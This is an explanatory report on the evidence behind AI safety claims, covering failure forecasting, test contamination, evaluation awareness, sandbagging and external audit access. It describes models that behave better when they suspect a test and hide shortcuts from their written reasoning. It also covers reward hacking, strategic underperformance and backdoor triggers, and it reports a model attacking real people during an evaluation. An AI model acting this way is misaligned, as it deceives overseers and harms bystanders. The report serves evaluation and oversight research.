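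Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has since built up such evidence with paying passengers. It passed one million miles without a human driver in January 2023, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023), and had reached 271.3 million by June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That works out at about three crashes instead of 58. A count that small could be partly luck, but even the eight or nine crashes Waymo might have had with average luck would be less than a sixth of the human figure. The miles were enough to settle this question because the difference was so large.

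An independent study by IIHS, a research institute that insurers fund, supports the general finding. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, counting only crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles and 64 crashes, according to Carrier Management (2026). It gives no rates for other companies' cars, because only Waymo's mileage was available.

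Waymo has not passed Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths, although its total is now close to 275 million miles. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries and considers its mileage too low to analyse deaths alone. At the 2013 national rate, 275 million miles of driving would result in only about three deaths. The national rate also includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

Waymo's results for individual cities show that having no crashes is stronger evidence of safety when more crashes were expected. The company reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have been expected to have about ten such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had less than a one in 10,000 chance of having none. In Atlanta, the expected number was only about 1.9, so such a fleet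 would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

### Predicting failures that the test did not find

A language model's answers contain more information than a count of failures. For example, a model may refuse the same request 9,999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this extra information to predict failures that a small test would miss. They call the chance that a request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability, and they estimate the highest elicitation probability among many more requests than were tested.

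Suppose the most dangerous of 100 test requests gets a harmful answer once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the most dangerous of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 attempts (10⁻⁴). Testing ten times as many requests cut the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 requests and 1.8 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 requests would then get a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, although no request the developer tested did so more than once in 10,000.

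To make this extrapolation, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory implies that, under fairly general conditions, the highest scores in a large sample follow one of three patterns. The researchers assume the pattern in which the top score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

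The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote up to 100,000 requests for each substance, so the researchers could check forecasts from a small set against results from a much larger one. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the combinations of set sizes and models they tried, the figure was 72%.

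A forecast that is off by a factor of ten could put the risk at one in 1,000 when it is really one in 100. Some errors were much larger, and the average across all combinations was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false confidence.

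Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

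The forecasts depend on the test requests and the later ones coming from the same source. Jones and colleagues ensured this by generating both with one set of instructions. They also tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, because checking a forecast for billions would cost too much. They expect the line to extend that far, but their experiments cannot confirm it.

### When the test no longer applies

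The zero-failure bound also assumes that future uses resemble the test. Suppose the developer's 1,000 clean requests were all in English, and 1% of real requests are in a language in which the safeguards never work. The bound would still be 0.3%, but at 10 million uses a day, requests in that language alone would cause 100,000 failures. More tests in English would lower the bound without revealing any of these failures. Repeating a test with poor construct validity has the same problem.

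Waymo's record has similar limits. The IIHS study found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026). In Austin, their crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers', though the sample was small. Analysts warn that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so the 271 million miles offer little evidence about driving in a blizzard.

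The average failure rate is much less useful when someone is attacking the system. Suppose a filter lets through only one in a million harmful requests chosen at random. An attacker whose program sends a million different requests has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse or share it. Attackers can also improve on partly successful attempts, so they may need far fewer than a million. Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who do not adapt in this way.

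Testers can imitate attackers by searching for failures instead of sampling requests at random. Finding one proves that the weakness exists. If they find none, they can't use the zero-failure bound, because their attempts were not a random sample of what attackers will try. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can look for the wrong kind of attack or find failures too rare to occur in normal use.

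Test results for one version of a model may not apply to the next. Suppose a developer changes its model every week and runs 1,000 trials on each version without a failure. After a year it has 52,000 clean trials and could calculate an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.006%. That bound applies to the latest version only if none of the changes affected safety. Without this assumption, the bound for the latest version is still 0.3%, based on its own 1,000 trials. A developer that fixes a failure also has a new version, which it has to test from the start.

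Waymo pools miles driven by many versions of its software. It defends this by noting that recent miles make up a growing share of the total and that dividing the data would make each comparison less precise. The pooled record is good evidence that the service as a whole has prevented injuries, but weaker evidence about the next version of the software, which Waymo assesses separately before release.

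### Releasing in stages

One reply is that a developer can gather the missing data by releasing a product gradually. It could start with 1,000 uses, look for failures, and double the number if it finds none. Going from 1,000 uses to more than 10 million takes 14 doublings. After n uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, so the developer can expect at most about three failures in the next n uses, however large n is. If a failure occurs, the developer can stop the release and fix the product before most people have it.

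The data also come from real users, who do things testers did not think of. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers use requests from a small trial release to make their test sets more realistic, although this doesn't account for later changes in how people use the model. They also propose applying their forecasts during deployment. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability so far and estimate how much longer the model could run at low risk. This could provide a warning before the first failure.

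Staged release works only if someone notices the failures. If monitoring catches a share d of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after n apparently clean uses is 3/(dn). With a monitor that catches one failure in ten, a million apparently clean uses give the same bound as 100,000 with perfect monitoring. Driverless car crashes are relatively easy to notice, because the cars' sensors record collisions and US rules require operators to report every crash involving an injury. But someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot may believe it and never complain. Even a deliberate search can miss failures, as Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models did.

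The early users also have to resemble the later ones. A developer worried about misuse will sensibly give a new model first to people it trusts, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a month without an attack by trusted partners is little evidence about what criminals will do when they get access.

For most products, three more failures would be tolerable while the developer finds out how safe the product is. A hospital can accept a few missed sepsis cases if nurses are still checking patients and the tool helps overall. But a developer can't rely on learning from failures when a single one could help someone start an epidemic. After a stage with a million uses and no failures, there could still be about three failures in the next million, and the developer could not take back instructions the system had already given.

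In such cases the developer needs other reasons to think that failure is very unlikely. The developer can use several safeguards, so that a harmful request has to get past all of them. If two filters each pass 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on each one's failure rate is 0.3%, and multiplying the two bounds gives about nine failures in a million. Showing this by testing the whole system would take more than 300,000 clean trials. But the multiplication is valid only if the filters fail independently. An attacker will look for a request that gets past both, and if the same company trained both filters on similar data, the same disguise may work on both.

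## Models that recognise tests, and tests that leak into training

A clean test result is poor evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model had already seen the questions, or if it recognised the test and behaved differently because of it. Narrow tools can have the first problem, for example when a sepsis tool is tested on patients whose records were in its training data. Frontier models can also have the second because, unlike a sepsis tool, they can recognise signs that they are being tested.

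### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means test questions, or close copies of them, have entered a model's training data. It happens easily because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where researchers publish benchmarks and others copy and discuss them. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out.

Suppose a model can solve a share a of a benchmark's questions and has memorised the answers to a share c, which are no easier or harder than the rest. Its score will be

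c + (1 − c) × a

A model that can solve 60% of the questions and has memorised 20% of the answers scores 68%. A weaker model that can solve 30% scores 44% with the same amount of memorisation. Contamination therefore raises the weaker model's score more, narrowing the gap between the two models from 30 points to 24.

A developer can search its training data for long word-for-word matches with test questions, but this misses translations and paraphrases. Some benchmark creators put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in every file. A model that can reproduce the canary has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. Outsiders, who rarely see the training data, can give a model the first half of a question and check whether it produces the second half word for word. If it does, that is strong evidence of contamination. A model can also benefit from a question that it can't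 recite, so failing this test doesn't rule out contamination.

Testers can also compare a model's scores on old questions and new ones of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write about 1,200 new problems without help from language models, and checked that the new set was about as hard as the old one. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that those models had partly memorised the set. With sets of this size and scores near 80%, a drop of up to about 3 points could be chance, so the method can miss mild contamination.

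Keeping questions private prevents most leaks, but then outsiders can't check whether the questions are good. The developer also receives every question the first time someone runs the test through its interface, so the tester has to trust the developer not to train on them. New questions can't have leaked until the next model's training data is collected, but experts have to write them, and scores from different rounds are comparable only if the questions are equally hard. Altering old questions takes the least work, since a program can change the names and numbers in a maths problem thousands of times. But a model that has memorised the method still has an advantage, and awkward new numbers can lower the score of a model that had memorised nothing.

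Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, so a contaminated test for dangerous abilities is more likely to cause a false alarm than false reassurance. In a test of behaviour, contamination can cause false reassurance, because a model trained on published descriptions of safety tests may have learned what such tests look like and which behaviour passes.

### Asking a model whether it is in a test

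Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. The simplest way to measure it is to show the model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) did this with nine frontier models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best result was an AUC of 0.83, where random guessing would score 0.5. For transcripts of agents at work, the AUC reached 0.95.

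Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts and got AUCs from 0.76 to 0.89. The results aren't directly comparable with Needham's because the transcripts differed, but the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributes the finding to Neo Research, whose tests included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

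The result depends on which questions the tester asks. Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model, and found that asking every model the same ones could lower the measured AUC by up to 0.08. The result also depends on which model the real conversations came from. All six models in one experiment rated conversations with Claude as more natural than those with GPT or Gemini, so a model might seem to detect tests when it is partly detecting which company's model wrote the replies.

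Asking a model whether it is being tested also prompts it to consider that possibility. A high AUC shows that the model can tell tests from real use when asked, but it doesn't show that the model considers the question unprompted while it works. The method also depends on the model answering honestly.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a tester can count how often they mention a possible test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such mentions rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They treat these counts as a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

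The newest figure is higher still. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

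A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily believe that it is, and there is no matching figure for Mythos 5.2 in ordinary use. If the model wondered about tests in most real tasks as well, the 96% figure would be little evidence that it could tell tests from real use. The figure does mean that AISI had almost no runs in which the model was clearly not thinking about tests. Anthropic also says that the model's suspicion of tests makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic had already listed as a limitation that test awareness might be more common than it believed.

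Training can make written reasoning misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An assessor who read only the reasoning could have mistaken the 61% fall for an improvement in behaviour. Google gives this run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

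The same could happen with test awareness. If a developer penalised a model for mentioning tests, the model would mention them less often whether or not it had stopped noticing them. An outside assessor therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model's reasoning before deciding how much weight to give it. Even if no developer makes this mistake, reading the reasoning may become less useful because, according to AISI, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their steps. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

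### Examining a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look for signs of test awareness in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it works. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for interpreting this activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal signs are connected to a specific choice the model made.

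In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures don't contradict AISI's 96%, because Anthropic counted only cases in which awareness seemed to affect a choice, and the two organisations used different tests. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether to adjust the other test results up or down.

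### Whether models behave differently in tests

If a model behaves differently in runs where it mentions a test, that is weak evidence that awareness changes its behaviour, because the most contrived scenarios may both look like tests and provide the strongest incentive to misbehave. Changing only the model's awareness gives stronger evidence.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with concepts such as fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, so its good behaviour had depended partly on its suspicion that it was being tested. Suppressing those patterns may also have changed other things about the model, but Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour decreased when researchers did the reverse and increased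 the model's awareness of being tested.

A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The comparison may also understate the effect of awareness, because a model that already suspects a test will behave partly as if it had read the line.

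OpenAI got a different result with other models. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions for the correct objective and an incorrect one. The two findings are compatible, since peralice's line hinted at the objective by telling the model that the benchmark measured its behaviour.

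Hsu and Arnesen also compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or restriction partway through a long task. All six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrongly stated what the test was about. Test awareness can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, as well as safer.

A model may behave badly in a test because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. That belief can be wrong, and it can also be an excuse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were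 simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

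Even imperfect recognition of tests could greatly distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and it suspects one in 80% of tests and 20% of real tasks. It might then misbehave in only 20% of tests but 80% of real tasks, so its rate of misbehaviour in tests will be a quarter of the rate in real use. The tester could correct for this by multiplying by four, but only if they knew how often the model suspects a test in real use.

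### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Noticing a test isn't enough to show sandbagging, since the model could respond by trying harder or behaving more cautiously. A low score isn't enough either, since the model may lack the ability, refuse the task or have poor tools. Hsu and Arnesen found lower success rates in tests, but these aren't evidence of sandbagging because misunderstanding the objective could explain them.

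Sandbagging matters most in tests for dangerous abilities. A model that sandbagged on a biology test could appear to be below a capability threshold, and the developer might release it without the safeguards it needed.

There is good evidence that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, but much less that they do so unprompted. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says that models can sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but that AISI had not yet found a model that tried to do so spontaneously. That was in January 2026, and models have become much more capable since then. Google now treats checking for sandbagging as a standard part of testing, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance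 in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

A clumsy attempt to underperform is easy to detect. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing gives about 25 correct answers. Guessing would give 10 or fewer less than once in 1,000 tests, so a model that gets only 10 right probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But a model that aimed for a believable score, such as that of its predecessor, would pass this check.

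Testers can also train the model briefly on a few correct answers. A model that lacks a skill usually can't learn it from a handful of examples, so a large jump in its score suggests that the ability was already there. The jump doesn't prove that the model was hiding the ability, because a model that wasn't sandbagging may also improve once the examples make clear what the task requires. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. The organisers of such a game know which models are underperforming on purpose, so they can count a method's misses and false alarms, which testers can't do with a new frontier model.

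### Building tests from real conversations

Building a test from real conversations can make it harder for a model to recognise. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about its use of tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

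They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The new model showed signs of test awareness about as often in the simulated conversations as in real ones, and far less often than in traditional tests. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before.

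Predicting the rates themselves was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues mostly blame differences between the simulation and the real product, especially in the tools available to the model. They calculate that without those differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

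Realistic tools are hardest to provide for agents, because an agent's next step may depend on files or websites that have changed since the original conversation. The main experiments excluded OpenAI's coding product, business customers and conversations with attached files, so they provide the least evidence about agents, whose tests are often the easiest to recognise. Williams and colleagues report promising early results from simulating the tools.

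The method is also poorly suited to rare disasters. In the GPT-5.4 study, the researchers aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about three in 100,000 cases. Requests from people trying to make a weapon may be far rarer, and conversations with an old model can't include uses that only the new one makes possible. Developers still need deliberately difficult tests for these cases, even if models recognise such tests more easily.

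Real conversations are private, which gives the developer an advantage over outside assessors. OpenAI tried substituting about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of its models write new final replies. The forecasts were less accurate than with private conversations, but still informative. People now use AI differently, so an assessor who relies on these older conversations may miss newer problems.

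### Checking against real use and internal activity

Hsu and Arnesen compare test results with behaviour in use, which shows whether a particular test predicts that behaviour. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two directly. But a developer can't make this comparison before release unless it first deploys the model internally, and the comparison covers only situations that occur in both testing and use. For example, a developer can compare how an agent responds to ordinary access restrictions, but it can't safely collect real examples of how the agent acts when it has a chance to do something catastrophic.

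The *Alignment Forum* essay *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that this difficulty also affects the other methods. Researchers need data from deployment to check whether a model's written reasoning or internal activity accurately reflects its awareness of tests. A test that seems realistic by these measures may still contain a clue that neither picks up.

Before release, testers can suppress a model's internal signs of test awareness, run the same test again and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, the original result was too favourable. If nothing changes, that is some reassurance, provided the suppression worked. The ideal, according to cheema, is a model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, because test results would then stay useful even as models get better at recognising tests. Suppressing awareness is a direct way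 to find out how close a model is to that ideal, but it requires access to the model's internal workings (white-box access), which outside testers have mostly lacked.

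## What outside assessors are allowed to see

An outside assessor's conclusions about an AI system depend heavily on what the developer lets them see. At the end of 2025, most assessors of frontier models had the same access as ordinary customers, according to Brundage and colleagues. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that assessors often get little information and time. A few have since been given more access, including METR, Apollo Research and two others that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers this less than the company's chief executive had promised.

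### Kinds of access

An assessor with black-box access can only send queries to a product, which can reveal faults but doesn't let the assessor examine its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the assessor can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter.

An assessor who can turn the safeguards off can find out how much harm the model could do if every safeguard failed, and which safeguard prevents most of that harm.

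The model's written reasoning can show why it gave an answer, for example that it treated the question as a possible test. But training can make that record misleading, as Google's accidental penalty on reasoning showed.

White-box access lets an assessor examine the model's internal workings and calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output. The assessor can use this to search for attacks instead of guessing. These attacks often look like gibberish that a person would be unlikely to think of. The assessor can also train the model further, which may bring back a dangerous ability that the developer had trained it not to show. Grey-box access is partial, such as access to the probabilities the model gives each possible next word.

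*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access to mean access to training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results. These help an assessor decide where to look. For example, if the people who rated a model's answers during training all came from one country, the assessor knows which biases to test for first. The training data itself can also contain faults. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

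Interviews with staff can show whether a company follows its written policies. For example, a policy may require a safety review before each release, but engineers may say they usually hold it afterwards.

### Faults that queries would miss

Suppose someone plants documents in a coding model's training data that teach it to write insecure code whenever a request contains a particular eight-letter string, and the model otherwise behaves normally. There are about 209 billion eight-letter strings, so an assessor who tried a million of them at random would have about a one in 209,000 chance of finding the right one.

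Casper and colleagues list hidden triggers of this kind (backdoors) among the failures that queries don't reliably find. The assessor could search for the planted documents if she had the training data. White-box access would let her alter the model's internal activity and see whether insecure code appears, without knowing the string. Neither method is certain to work, but both are far more likely to succeed than guessing the string.

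Casper and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An assessor who can only query the model can compare its answers to self-described liberals and conservatives, but finding no difference on 1,000 questions doesn't rule one out on others. With white-box access, she could train a simple program to guess a user's politics from the model's internal activity. Failure of all such programs to beat chance would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers to users' politics. Success would be much weaker evidence that it does, because a capable model told "I'm a conservative" probably represents that fact internally whether or not it panders.

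Queries also have advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats them as the minimum access necessary, because they provide concrete evidence about the actual system and the same test works on any model. The paper also considers the results guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That claim was too strong even in 2024, and it is clearly wrong for models that recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026) cites test awareness as a reason outside evaluators need white-box access.

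### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose take account of the auditor's access, the time spent, and how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on and off; written reasoning; selected documents; a few interviews | Most of what the company says | Standard tests and documents revealed no glaring problem with one system |
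| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company did what it said in the areas examined |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; relevant internal messages; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There were no large undisclosed training runs, and most concealment would have come to light |
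| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | The company's claims hold even if it is trying to deceive |

The assurance level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

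In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at that level. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and wanted the most advanced developers to aim for AAL-2 in the near term.

They said AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if serious investment began soon, but were unsure of both dates. Some of the missing technology is under development. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a model, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Countries such as the United States and China might need AAL-4 to check each other's compliance with any agreement on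 AI safety.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that nobody can get substantial help from its models with making a biological weapon.

At AAL-1, an auditor spends three weeks testing the company's main model. With the filters off, the model gives substantial help with harmful requests, so the company's safety claim depends on the filters. With them on, none of her 2,000 harmful requests succeeds. She can report that she found no way past the filters in three weeks, but she has to take the company's word that customers get the version she tested.

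At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and examines the model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging. She also compares statistical patterns in the public model's answers with those of the version she tested, to check that they are the same model. In the release records, she finds that a drug company received a version without the biology filter. Staff tell her that a manager approved this by email, skipping the review that company policy requires. The claim now needs an exception that the AAL-1 audit would have missed, and there may be other exceptions in records she did not sample.

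At AAL-3, an outside assessor can examine every model and check a full account of how the company has used its chips. She discovers that 400 employees use a research model with no filters. When an engineer loosens a filter on the public product, an automatic monitor alerts her the same day.

At AAL-4, the auditors consider whether the company is running a hidden, unfiltered copy for a favoured customer and falsifying its logs. Several independent teams check the chips, visit data centres unannounced and offer rewards to staff who report unrecorded computing. These checks would make it very hard for the company to lie about which models exist and who uses them, but everyone involved could still be wrong about whether a more skilled attacker could get past the filters.

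### Why audit the whole company

The flaws in this claim lay outside the company's main product. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about the part it examined but misleading about the company's overall risk. An auditor can make this error by examining only the company's safest product, or by testing a product with different filters and tools from the ones customers use.

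Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out when other software splits it into many innocent-looking steps. Similarly, a company may guard its public product well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) poorly protected. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any filters. At least two frontier AI companies have had research-related secrets stolen.

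Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. Hardware matters partly because unexplained chip use could reveal a model the auditor hasn't been told about.

AAL-1, the minimum that Brundage and colleagues themselves recommend, falls well short of this because it mostly covers a single system. A reader could easily mistake a good AAL-1 report for approval of the whole company, so Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state which assumptions would have to be true for the findings to apply more widely.

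### When findings should expire

Even a thorough audit describes a company only as it was when the audit took place. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and the changes that would require a new review. After such a change, the certificate would be suspended or downgraded until an auditor had completed that review. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

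Auditors could check some things more often than others. They might review a company's management once or twice a year, look at major decisions whenever it trains or releases a model, and use automatic monitoring for settings that can change daily.

Agreeing on which changes matter is harder. Connecting the developer's model to a search engine could let it find dangerous information it never learned in training, so the finding about its filters should probably lapse. A redesigned logo should make no difference. But developers make many changes whose effects are unclear, and they update their products much more often than aircraft makers do. If every small adjustment voided the certificate, the developer would hardly ever have a valid one, but if only a new model voided it, the developer could loosen a filter and stay certified.

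### Leaks and costs

Developers worry that giving assessors deep access will leak trade secrets, or let criminals get hold of a model and run it without safeguards. In 2021, while lobbying over the EU's draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

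Assessors can examine a model without taking a copy away. They can work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. They can also use an interface that runs their analysis on the developer's servers and returns only the results. Some results would let the recipient reconstruct the model, however, so someone has to settle disputes over what the assessor may ask for. Casper and colleagues consider the design of such interfaces an unsolved research problem.

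Contracts and professional penalties can discourage leaks too, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

Assessors also have secrets, especially their unpublished test questions. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that any arrangement should protect both sides' secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google's attempt to do this. AVERI, the research institute where Brundage works, and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested a Gemini model inside a sealed computing environment on Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI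 model*, the assessors could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the assessors' prompts or the model's responses.

The pilot improved on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute, which used only public material. It made black-box testing more private and reduced the danger that test questions would end up in training data. But the testing went no deeper, because the assessors were still sending prompts and studying responses. The model was also a small one from an older generation, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

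An assessor that asks for a model without safeguards needs security to match, because some of the danger comes from its own tests. The UK AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations after Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people during one of the institute's tests. It was able to resume most of its testing around the end of September, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them.

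Another objection is cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the highest levels several million dollars a year. While audits are voluntary, these costs fall only on careful companies. Brundage and colleagues reply that audits can help a company win customers and catch problems before they become expensive, and that wide participation would spread the burden more fairly.

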